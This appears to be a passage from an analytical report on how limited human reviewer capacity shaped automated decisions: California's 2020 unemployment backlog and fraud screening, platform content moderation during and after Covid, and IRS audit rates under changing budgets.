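EDD tried to handle the volume by adding staff. In the four units that Richardson and Pahlka counted, new hires and transfers from other work raised staff numbers from 659 in January to 2,028 in August. Identity verification grew from 20 people to 460.

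But the training manual for claims work is 800 pages long, and Richardson and Pahlka found that new employees needed six months to learn to process claims, so someone hired in April would be ready in October. Meanwhile, EDD had assigned its experienced processors to teach them, in online classes of up to 180. Each day an experienced processor spent on training meant about 24 fewer finished claims. EDD had more reviewers, but on average each finished fewer cases. In one unit, which recalculates benefits when wage records are wrong, a task took two to five times as long in July as in January. That unit had also gained 515 people, and the strike team found no work in the queue for the unit's most junior grade.

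The call centre expanded even faster, from 1,270 people in January to 5,640 in October. Full training had taken 10 to 13 months, and EDD cut it to nine. It also created a new grade of agent trained to do little more than help with passwords and registration. According to the California State Auditor, these agents had to put 29% of the calls they answered on a list for someone else to return. Richardson and Pahlka estimated that in the first week of August, at most 1.4% of calls to the new helpline ended with the problem solved.

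The strike team found that new staff had lowered output where the work needed long experience, but could raise it in simpler tasks that were also holding up claims, such as sorting mail and checking identity documents. At an October hearing, reported in the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *1.57 million claims unresolved*, Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris described this finding more broadly, saying the team had found the hiring a waste of money that made things worse. EDD's director, Sharon Hilliard, replied that the department needed all the new people and had moved them to other tasks until training could continue.

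### Two weeks without new claims

On 19 September, EDD stopped taking new claims for two weeks so that experienced staff could work on old ones and the department could install a new identity check. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *EDD announces reset* (2020) put the backlog at nearly 600,000 people who had waited more than 21 days for a decision, plus about a million who had received payments but then changed their claims and were waiting for EDD to resolve them. The widely quoted figure of 1.6 million therefore included many people who had already been paid something.

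Staff processed 246,000 cases during the halt on new applications, according to Route Fifty's *California's Unemployment Backlog Grew to Over 1 Million Applications* (2020). But the backlog was still 1.57 million on 30 September. The halt did not affect the fortnightly certifications of existing claimants, which by then produced most of the overdue work. At least 136,000 people who wanted to apply had to wait until the halt ended.

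The published backlog also caused confusion because it included claims that were not waiting on EDD. EDD reported 685,700 backlogged claims in mid-December, but when the California State Auditor asked how many of them had a payment delayed by EDD's own unfinished work, it counted 17,500. About 346,000 of the others were waiting for claimants to send in a certification. In January 2021, EDD cut the time allowed for certifying from 120 days to 30, and more than 250,000 claims dropped out of the published backlog although nobody had resolved them.

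The new identity check came from ID.me, a private company. Applicants uploaded identity documents and a selfie, and if the software couldn't make a match, they could speak to an ID.me employee by video. The strike team expected the system to raise the share of claims that EDD could process automatically to 91%. A progress report discussed at the October hearing found that ID.me was verifying only 64% of applicants automatically, and some people waited more than an hour for its call centre.

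By November, EDD was processing more than 90% of new online claims without its own staff, up from about 57% before ID.me and 30% before the pandemic. Part of the increase came from a program introduced in March that applied looser rules to claims that would otherwise have gone to staff. The deferral rate had fallen from 70% to under 10% in less than a year, while volume rose many times over. One would expect this fall if capacity mattered, but it came late. For most of 2020, EDD sent staff far more claims than they could finish.

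By its own estimate, ID.me also turned away about 144,000 legitimate applicants, or 20%, in its first eight weeks because they failed to verify their identity. They then had to apply on paper or by phone, which meant more work for EDD's staff.

### The 1.4 million suspended claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) screened all 9.7 million of its unique claims for fraud with help from the data company Thomson Reuters, then stopped payment on 1.4 million of them, or one in seven. CBS Sacramento's *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* reported that EDD had found about 3.5 million "potentially fraudulent" claims in all and had already disqualified nearly 2 million of them.

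State documents confirm the 1.4 million directly and support the larger figure. EDD counted 1.6 million claims that it stopped before paying anything, and the auditor added about 597,000 suspicious claims that EDD had paid. Adding the 1.4 million suspensions brings the total to about 3.6 million, if the groups don't overlap.

EDD's staff would have needed more than two years of working days to review the suspended claims at 2,400 a day. EDD could flag so many because it passed most of the work to the claimants, who had to prove their identity through ID.me. Until they did, EDD withheld payment by default.

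Two months later, EDD gave reporters an update on the 1.1 million people it had told to verify their identity. The table uses the figures in Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. (EDD's letter to the auditor in January had put the number at more than 1.2 million.)

| Position on 18 February 2021 | People or claims | Share of 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
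| Verified their identity | 409,000 | 37% |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 | 41% |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 | 6% |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 | 6% |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | about 89,000 | 8% |

At least 37% of the flags were wrong about identity. The true share depends mostly on how many of the 454,000 people who never opened the email were genuine claimants. Many may have been fraudsters who had abandoned a stolen identity, and others may have been unemployed people who missed the message or took it for a scam. If all 454,000 were fraudsters, the screening worked fairly well, but if even a third were genuine, more than half of the 1.1 million flags were wrong.

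EDD's later figures don't settle the question. Its *Fraud Tools Assessment* credits Thomson Reuters' screening with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. That is close to the roughly 691,000 people who had not verified their identity by February, so EDD may again have counted claims as fraudulent because people didn't respond. The same document estimates that ID.me had blocked 2.64 million fraudsters by the end of 2022, slightly more than the number of people who tried to verify their identity and failed.

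### Frozen cards

EDD paid benefits onto debit cards issued by Bank of America. In September 2020, EDD told the bank to freeze 344,000 of the cards on suspicion of fraud. According to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD’s Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021), EDD had no plan for unfreezing the cards of legitimate claimants and was slow to admit that it had ordered the freeze.

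Cardholders who reported money stolen from their accounts were entitled to an investigation by the bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that from autumn 2020 the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter, which it used to reject claims and freeze accounts. In July 2022, the Bureau and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank a total of \$225 million over its handling of unemployment benefit cards. The Bureau also ordered the bank to compensate the people affected.

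Both EDD's identity rules and the bank's filter left honest people without money. The rules had sent people to wait for an investigation in a queue that hardly moved. The filter had no such queue, but only because it removed the investigation.

### The case for more screening

Many officials drew the opposite lesson from 2020, that California had screened too little and too late. The California State Auditor found that from March to December EDD paid about \$10.4 billion of \$111 billion on claims it later decided might be fraudulent. About \$810 million of the total went to claims in prisoners' names. CalMatters' *How EDD failed to detect fraud* (2021) reports that EDD processed 7.4 million claims before it began to flag addresses with unusually many claims, and that more than 1,700 had come from one address. State officials said in January 2021 that total losses could reach \$31 billion.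 By October they estimated at least \$20 billion, or over 11% of all benefits paid since the pandemic began, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024).

Other states had similar trouble. Arizona told reporters that almost 900,000 of about a million claims under a new federal programme for the self-employed were fraudulent. Applicants had no employer to confirm their wages, and payments could be backdated by months, so a stolen identity was worth more than usual.

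Some of California's losses resulted directly from its efforts to pay people faster. In April 2020, EDD removed a safeguard against paying people with unconfirmed identities. EDD did not understand what the safeguard did and left it off until August. About \$1 billion of the \$10.4 billion went out as a result. Until late July, staff also had to read daily reports of thousands of suspicious claims and stop each payment by hand.

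The sums weaken the strike team's argument that the identity checks weren't worth their cost. EDD paid an average of about \$17,400 on each suspicious claim. If checks find one impostor in every 228 cases and each one found saves that much, a check avoids an expected loss of about \$76. A processor who handles 24 claims a day spends about 20 minutes on each, which should cost well under \$76. By Chow's rule, even checks that find so few impostors can be worth doing, provided somebody does them straight away.

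In summer 2020, about 227 other people went through the same check for each impostor that EDD caught, and a claim that went to staff took more than three weeks. Whether the check was worthwhile therefore depends on whether that delay cost an unemployed person more than \$76. For someone who had no wages and needed the money for rent, it very probably did. But if the true fraud rate was several times higher than the strike team measured, as EDD believed, the answer is less clear.

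EDD could have used its 2,400 daily reviews better. For six months, its rules flagged a claim for having an extra middle initial but not for coming from an address that had already produced hundreds of others, which was surely more suspicious. With better rules, the same staff might have caught more fraud and delayed fewer people.

### Since the surge

In July 2021, California announced that it would keep paying many existing claimants while it investigated their eligibility, a change that could allow payments to up to 100,000 people. In January 2022, EDD and Thomson Reuters adjusted the fraud rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants. In 2022, the tool stopped 50,725 claims that EDD counts as fraudulent, compared with more than 700,000 in 2020.

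People still do part of the identity check, but many of them now work for the contractor. In early 2022, applicants whom ID.me's software couldn't verify waited an average of 75.6 minutes for a video interview, and EDD later reported that the wait had fallen to three minutes. The queue at EDD can still grow suddenly. In one month of 2022, the department received as many as 47,000 suspicious claims by post and fax, when it would normally expect about 7,000 such applications in total. EDD held them all, wrote to every applicant, and warned that genuine claims would probably take longer.

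Other states are trying to make each human decision faster. In 2024, Nevada signed a contract with Google for software that drafts a decision from the record of an unemployment appeal hearing for a human referee to check. A person still signs every decision, so the deferral rate for those appeals remains 100%, but a referee who starts from a draft can finish more appeals in a day. If referees have a long queue and accept nearly every draft, the state will have automated most of its appeals without changing the share that people officially review.

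## What did platforms do when content moderators were sent home?

California ran short of reviewers in 2020 because claims surged. Social media companies ran short that spring because they sent their reviewers home to protect them from Covid-19. That decision was unrelated to the posts awaiting review, so the episode is close to an experiment. If the companies had set review thresholds by risk alone, losing reviewers would have lengthened the queues and left the thresholds unchanged.

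The effect of losing reviewers is hard to isolate, because lockdowns also changed what people posted and the companies kept improving their software. The companies also didn't say how many reviewers they had lost. In August a journalist asked Facebook whether human review had fallen by half or to a third. According to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, replied that the company had no exact numbers and that how effective reviewers were at home also mattered.

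### YouTube's two options

YouTube's software normally flags suspect videos, and people decide whether they break the rules. Each quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos. At the start of the pandemic, YouTube told creators that software would begin removing some videos without human review.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* reports that the company let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be legitimate. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

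A platform that uses two thresholds can narrow the band of cases that people review in two ways. It can raise the lower threshold, so that more videos pass automatically, or lower the upper one, so that software removes more. The shortage of reviewers explains why YouTube had to narrow the band, but not why it did so by lowering the upper threshold. That choice depends on whether wrongly leaving a video up is worse than wrongly removing one.

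Suppose a video has a probability $\pi$ of breaking the rules and no reviewer is free. Let $L_{\text{up}}$ be the cost of leaving up a video that breaks the rules, and $L_{\text{down}}$ the cost of taking down one that doesn't. Removing the video has the lower expected cost when

$$\pi L_{\text{up}} > (1-\pi)L_{\text{down}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \pi > \frac{L_{\text{down}}}{L_{\text{up}} + L_{\text{down}}}.$$

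If leaving up a harmful video is as bad as removing a legitimate one, software should remove any video that is more likely than not to break the rules. If it is nine times as bad, software should remove any video with more than a 10% chance of breaking them, and nine in ten of the videos right at that threshold will be legitimate. YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, presumably because it thought missed violations did the most harm there. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and they included dares and challenges posted innocently.

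YouTube also limited the harm from its mistakes. It didn't issue strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos removed without review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It kept some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, a milder default outcome than removal. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, so people still checked some automated removals, but only after a creator appealed. With 35 removals for every appeal, this took far fewer reviewer hours than checking every video before removal.

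### Twice the success rate on appeal

The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the numbers of appeals and reinstatements before and after the change. The percentages below are calculated from those figures and the number of removals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
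| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The counts show that YouTube's video removals rose by nearly 90% from the first quarter of 2020 to the second, although YouTube said they had more than doubled. The first quarter was a low starting point. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* puts removals in April to June 2019 at 8,988,500, so the increase over a year was 27%.

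The share of successful appeals almost certainly rose because the software made more mistakes than reviewers would have. If the first quarter's 166,000 appeals had been repeated and 25% of them had succeeded, about 75% of the additional appeals must have succeeded. YouTube said it had expected more errors.

But the 50% success rate probably overstates the share of all removals that were wrong, because people whose videos broke the rules had little reason to appeal. If everyone with a legitimate video had appealed, and YouTube had judged every appeal correctly, there would have been 161,000 wrongful removals. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 5.6 million. The true number is probably between the two, and the appeals can't narrow the range much.

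The doubling in the success rate of appeals also doesn't prove that the error rate doubled. A creator who loses a video but gets no strike may not bother to appeal unless the case is strong, which would raise the success rate even if the software were no less accurate. The mix of videos also changed, because YouTube removed videos most broadly in a few policy areas. Some videos reinstated in April may have been removed in March. Appeals also don't cover the harmful videos that stayed up, which were the errors YouTube most wanted to avoid.

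### What Facebook stopped removing

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. It sped up its shift to using software to rank posts for review, and the software made the first decision on more posts by itself.

Some work couldn't move to people's homes. Rosen told journalists that it was very hard to review graphic content with family around, so Facebook brought a small number of reviewers back into offices to do it. The shortage of hours was therefore worse for some kinds of content than for others. The table's figures for the number of posts Facebook acted on come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

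| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
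| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, blamed the shortage of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram acting on less suicide and self-injury content, and for Instagram acting on less child exploitation content. Software can use one reviewer's decision to remove many identical or nearly identical posts, so losing a reviewer can reduce removals by far more than the number the reviewer would have made by hand.

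The reviewer shortage can't explain every change in the table. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and its reviewers worked normally for at least two months of that second quarter-long period. Child exploitation removals fell on Instagram but rose on Facebook, although the same company runs both and the same shortage affected them. Rosen attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in several languages, which Facebook had begun to introduce before April.

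The following quarter provides another test, because reviewers were returning. Makhijani and colleagues put Facebook's actions on violent and graphic content at 19.2 million, up from 15.1 million, while actions on hate speech hardly changed, at 22.1 million. This is what one would expect if the first depended on people and the second mostly on software. (Meta revised some of its figures for violent content and self-injury in February 2021, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.)

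Fewer removals could also mean that people posted less harmful content. Facebook would normally check this by estimating how often users saw such posts, but it had prioritized removing content over measuring it and had no estimate for violent content that quarter.

### Appeals without a second look

Facebook mostly stopped hearing appeals, while YouTube added staff to handle them. Facebook told users that they could say they disagreed with a decision but that it probably wouldn't review the post again. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) attributes the change to a "temporary reduction in our content review capacity". No platform has said more directly that it dropped a human check because it lacked reviewer time.

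The digital rights group EFF compared how many posts Instagram restored before and after moderators were sent home. In the first quarter, users appealed about 8,100 removals for terrorism, and Instagram restored 500 posts after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second quarter there were no appeals, and Instagram restored 70 of the more than 380,000 posts it had removed. For child nudity and exploitation, it restored 16,200 posts after appeals in the first quarter and only 10 posts in total in the second.

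The software can't have become that much more accurate in three months, so many legitimate posts probably stayed down because nobody looked at them again. Facebook's figures for terrorism also suggest this. It restored 533,000 terrorism posts without an appeal, equal to 6% of those it removed that quarter. Its teams had been looking for patterns in users' complaints, and they may have found a fault in the software and reversed its decisions in bulk. A low number of restored posts can therefore mean either that there were few mistakes or that few people were checking for them.

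### Planning for a shortage

Planners can use Facebook's simulator, QUEST, to see the effects of a reviewer shortage before it happens. It replays past jobs, with the time each one took, against the reviewers' real schedules and skills. Planners can remove some of the reviewers, or only those with a particular skill, or increase the number of jobs as an election might. They can also add invented jobs to a queue, for example 200 hours of them, to see whether reviewers could keep up.

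One measure it produces is *review value*, the harm that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. Makhijani and colleagues estimate it from the severity of a post, the number of people likely to see it and the time a reviewer needs. Facebook aims to get the most review value from a fixed supply of reviewer time.

The best way to divide review work depends on the number of reviewers. In one simulation, 51 queues formed three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. Under the first plan, reviewers had to work through A, then B, then C. Under the second, they spent 60% of their time on A and C together and 40% on B. The first plan did better when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all their time went to A. With more reviewers, the second did better because they also reached C. A platform that loses many of its reviewers may therefore need to change its routing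 as well as its thresholds.

Another simulation tested how much priority to give posts about civic matters, health and Covid-19. The system ranked posts by their predicted views, and multiplied that number by a weight for posts on these subjects. With a weight of 4, reviewers' coverage of those subjects rose by at least half of the possible increase, and their coverage of widely seen posts as a whole fell only modestly.

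Planners also use QUEST to decide how many reviewers to hire and where, so over a year or more Facebook can match the number of reviewers to the work it wants done. In March 2020 it didn't have time to do this and had to limit the work to what the remaining reviewers could handle.

### Fewer reviewers by choice

Unlike the reductions of 2020, the cuts of 2025 and 2026 were the companies' choice. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta gave repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to software, although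 in 2020 it had brought people back into the office to review that kind of content.

By June, language models at Meta had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the figure more broadly, but the 90% is a share of review tasks, not of staff as the title says. For the content covered, going from 50% to 90% would cut the share left for people from 50% to 10%, a further drop of 80%. The deferral rate would also fall by 80%, even if Meta's classifiers flagged the same posts as before.

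Meta says it made the change because the models are better. In its tests, they made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Insiders told the *Financial Times* that the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI, which Meta denies. Some employees also said that the models still removed harmless posts and that Meta was moving too fast to measure how well they worked.

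Meta's figures, even if correct, are averages. A model can make fewer errors than people overall but more on satire or a new kind of scam, and people should still review those cases. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so with fewer reviewers it will have fewer new decisions to train them on.

An earlier change at Meta had more to do with policy. In January 2025 the company said that it would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post, and that for less serious violations it would wait for someone to report the post. WYSU (2025) described the company's changes in this period as a shift towards less restrained speech. A threshold changed for that reason isn't evidence about reviewer hours. By contrast, the 2026 announcement concerned who applies the rules, and EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* notes that Meta didn't plan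 to change the rules themselves.

It is harder to tell why TikTok cut jobs. In July 2026 it cut about 300 in Dublin, where part of its trust and safety team worked, after more than 400 trust and safety staff left its London offices the year before. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (Lo) reports that the company called this a reorganisation and didn't attribute it to AI moderation. But when TikTok closed its Nashville office, cutting about 250 jobs, it said that AI would play a larger role in detecting violations, according to 92Q's *DMV LOCAL RECAP*. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the overall change as a move to "AI-first moderation".

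TikTok says that automated systems found and deleted 97% of the material it removed between January and April 2026. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* reports this figure along with moderators' complaints that the software mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood. Both can be true because the 97% includes wrongful removals.

Platforms automated more in 2020 because they had lost reviewers, whereas Meta decided to automate in 2026 and then needed fewer reviewers. Its falling deferral rate therefore isn't evidence that a shortage of reviewer hours set the threshold. Automating more could still lead to a shortage later. In 2020, Facebook could put most of its reviewers back to work within months because they were only at home. If Meta lets its review contracts end and its models then fail on some new kind of post, it will have to find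 and train people first, as California did.

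## Do tax audit rates follow non-compliance or the enforcement budget?

Meta can decide how many reviewers to pay for, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gets nearly all its money from Congress, which has cut, raised and again cut its enforcement budget since 2010. Taxpayers' honesty is unlikely to have changed in step with the budget, so the IRS's record helps show whether risk or reviewer hours determines how many returns people check. In this section, a deferral is an *audit*, in which an examiner checks a return instead of the IRS accepting it as filed, and the deferral rate is the audit rate. The IRS generally has three years to audit a return, after which the return normally stands.

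### From a score to an examiner

Software does the first sorting of tax returns. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that most of the IRS's AI systems for finding non-compliance give a return a risk score or recommend it for audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. Other software follows fixed rules. One system looks for doubtful claims to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-paid workers, and another compares each return with what employers and banks reported. If the figures don't match, the IRS writes to the taxpayer, but it doesn't count this as an audit. Employees may therefore have a low audit rate only because software has already checked their wages.

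Large partnerships are harder to check. A partnership pays no tax itself but passes its profits and losses to its partners, who can number in the hundreds of thousands and include other partnerships. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), by the IRS's official watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS chose which of the largest partnerships to audit for the 2021 tax year. A model analysed 282,884 returns from partnerships with more than \$10 million in assets and picked out 1,617. Staff narrowed these to 150 and then to 78, and later added four partnerships with related transactions.

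The type of return largely determines who examines it. Tax examiners handle most EITC audits and other single-issue audits by mail. Revenue agents do field audits of individuals and businesses, and a separate division audits businesses with assets above \$10 million.

A mailed audit costs far less than a field audit because the examiner asks about one item and the taxpayer does much of the work by finding and sending the documents. In a field audit, a revenue agent may have to work through all of a business's accounts, and an audit of a complex partnership can take years. Field audit staff also cost more. Budget figures in TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist for the IRS to Develop a More Coordinated Approach* (2023) work out at about \$86,000 per full-time examination post in the division that audits credit claims by mail, and \$170,000 in the large-business division.

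When its budget is flat, the IRS funds each division according to the employees it already has. To move money from one kind of audit to another, managers have to wait for people to leave. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS didn't use its own estimates of unpaid tax to decide where to put examiners, because it thought the estimates were too limited. The IRS had set up a council in 2009 to plan audits across the agency, but the council had no authority over most of the divisions and was gone after 2015. Each division can therefore look for its riskiest returns, but the number it can audit depends heavily on how many people it employed the year before.

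### Fewer examiners, fewer audits

The IRS audited 1.4 million individual returns in fiscal year 2013, or one in 104, according to JD Supra. Audits had fallen for three years in a row. Between fiscal 2014 and 2018, total audits fell by 28% and examination staff by 24%, according to TIGTA figures reported by TheTaxBook, so audits per examiner fell by only about 5%.

The IRS froze hiring from 2011 until November 2017. By 2019, the agency's enforcement account paid for a third fewer staff than in 2010. The cuts did not result from a fall in cheating. Federal News Network's *IRS increases revenue from collections in 2017, in spite of shrinking staff* reports that audits fell in both the small-business division (by 38%) and the large-business division (by 41%) between 2013 and 2017.

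The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS estimated it at \$496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, \$540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019 and \$696 billion for 2022. The gap grows with prices and incomes, so the increase doesn't prove that people became less honest. But these figures show no sign that non-compliance fell by a quarter, as audits did.

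Audits also affect non-compliance. TIGTA cites research showing that they make taxpayers report more accurately, so a smaller budget could reduce the audit rate and increase non-compliance at the same time. If non-compliance rose because the IRS audited less, even perfect data on audit rates and non-compliance wouldn't show that the IRS was responding to risk.

Large partnerships show the change most clearly. For tax year 2011, the IRS audited 2.7% of the 140,577 partnerships with at least \$10 million in assets, which is about 3,800 audits. For 2023 there were 334,686 such partnerships and the rate was below 0.1%, or fewer than 335 audits. If the IRS had kept doing 3,800, growth in the number of partnerships would have cut the rate to 1.1%. The rest of the fall came from doing fewer audits. (The IRS may still open a few more for 2023, but the rate for 2019 was also only 0.1%.)

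### The budget goes up, then down

In 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act allocated an extra \$79.4 billion to the IRS through 2031, much of it for enforcement. The agency began hiring, but Congress later took back about two-thirds of the money, and the Trump administration cut the workforce in 2025. In August 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published figures covering both the expansion and the cuts. The table combines the figures reported in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To \$93.8 Billion In 2025*. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

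| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, individuals with income above \$400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Extra tax proposed by examiners | \$31.9 billion | \$29.0 billion | \$26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | \$7.1 billion | \$10.0 billion | \$6.5 billion |

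By 10 January 2026, the IRS had only 17,517 examination and collection staff left. TIGTA said staff cuts contributed to a 30% fall in individual audits started between 2024 and 2025. Taxgirl's counts by income add up to a 21% fall. The 30% figure fits better with the Taxpayer Advocate Service's finding, reported in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, that the IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025.

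The strongest evidence that audit rates follow the budget is that the IRS's small-business division put new audits on hold in March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) quotes TIGTA's explanation that this was "due to uncertainty around the availability of resources". Small firms' tax returns had not become more reliable since February. The division that oversees charities and other tax-exempt bodies also did less work, and TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) attributes most of the decreases to workforce changes and how the IRS allocated resources.

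Staffing alone doesn't explain two rows of the table. Partnership audits fell by 76%, and 86% of that fall came in 2024, when the number of staff rose by a third. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) links the fall to the loss of thousands of auditors. TIGTA also blamed a reorganisation, transfers of staff and delays in training. As in California's unemployment department, hiring people didn't immediately produce more finished work.

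The other exception is high-income audits. The IRS started nearly a quarter more of them in 2025 than in 2023, although it ended both years with about the same number of staff. This may be partly because staffing was still high in the first months of fiscal 2025. But in 2024 the IRS also decided to concentrate on high earners and complex returns, and it did fewer audits of people with incomes below \$400,000 while its workforce grew. The budget limits how much work examiners can do, but the agency's priorities also influence whom they audit.

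Audit revenue is a poor guide to audit activity in a particular year, because audits can take years to finish. Most of the \$10 billion in 2024 can't have come from audits started by new hires, and a few large corporate cases can change the total. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* notes that some of the decline could reverse as more cases close. The decline could also deepen, since the audits the IRS didn't start in 2025 would have brought in money later.

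Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. Revenue can rise while audits fall, because 87% of enforcement revenue in 2025 came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew people owed. Software can do much of this work. In 2025, the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to individuals who hadn't filed returns, after sending none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. But sending reminders doesn't uncover income that someone left off a return, and underreporting accounts for \$539 billion of the \$696 billion tax gap.

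### 483 letters and no audits

A fall in the number of audits can't show whether the audits the IRS didn't do would have been worthwhile. TIGTA's March 2026 report on partnerships comes closer to showing this because it follows a group of returns that the IRS had already flagged.

In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose closing balance for one year didn't match their opening balance for the next, and which hadn't attached the required explanation. It asked them to explain or correct the figures within 30 days, to help it decide which returns to audit.

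Of the 483 partnerships, 163 didn't reply. The IRS accepted the replies of 138 and rejected those of the other 182, for reasons such as insufficient evidence. In total, 345 partnerships hadn't given a satisfactory answer. In April 2024, the large-business division decided not to audit any of them. It said it needed its staff for higher-priority work and too little time remained.

The IRS was partly responsible for the shortage of time. It had planned for two revenue agents to review each reply at the same time but didn't have enough staff, so the second review began only after the first finished. TIGTA called the reviews unnecessarily duplicative. A single review per reply would have left the IRS more time and staff for audits.

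The deadline also cannot explain the whole decision. The IRS usually won't start an audit with less than 12 months left, and these returns were filed in 2022. If a partnership filed in September 2022, the IRS still had until about September 2024 to open an audit. Resources therefore probably mattered more than the deadline for at least some of the 345. The decision also came while the IRS was hiring, almost a year before the small-business division stopped its new audits.

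A mismatched balance sheet doesn't prove that anyone owes more tax. But the IRS never assessed whether the 345 needed an audit, so it can't claim it judged them low-risk. TIGTA thought this was unfair to the partnerships that had spent time and money replying, since those that ignored the letter faced no audit either.

Limited staff also restricted which returns the model could consider. The IRS ran its selection model for large partnerships only once for the 2021 tax year, and 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023 never went through it. The IRS said that it had too few classifiers and examiners, and that a single run left them enough time to do their work. It could easily have run the model again, but staff would have had to deal with the results. Some partnerships could escape this check because of when they filed, and TIGTA warned that others could take advantage of this.

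*IRS Audited 3% Of Rich Taxpayers Pegged As Flouting FATCA* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the IRS also audited just 3% of the taxpayers it had identified as breaking a law on reporting offshore accounts, who together held \$6.2 trillion abroad. This is weaker evidence of a staff shortage than the partnership letters, because we don't know why the IRS didn't audit the other 97%.

### What would another dollar of auditing bring in?

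If examiners' time limits the number of audits, another audit should be worth more than it costs. The Spokesman-Review's *IRS lost 31% of tax auditors in DOGE downsizing, watchdog finds* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research finding that each dollar spent auditing high-income taxpayers brings in \$6. TIGTA cites a study with IRS participation that put the return at \$20 for audits of complex partnerships.

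Both figures are averages, and the next audit should bring in less. In the example of the agency with twenty reviewers, the next review avoided a little under half as much loss as the average review. At the same ratio, another dollar spent on high-income audits would still bring in nearly \$3. The next audit would fail to pay for itself only if it brought in less than a sixth of the average.

Breaking even may be too low a standard for audits. When an audit recovers \$100 of unpaid tax, the money moves from a taxpayer to the government, but the examiner's time and the accountant's fees are used up. Audits also burden people who owe nothing. A government that gave weight to these drawbacks might want each dollar spent on auditing to bring in two or three. Deterrence is a reason to accept a lower return, because an audit can persuade other people to pay.

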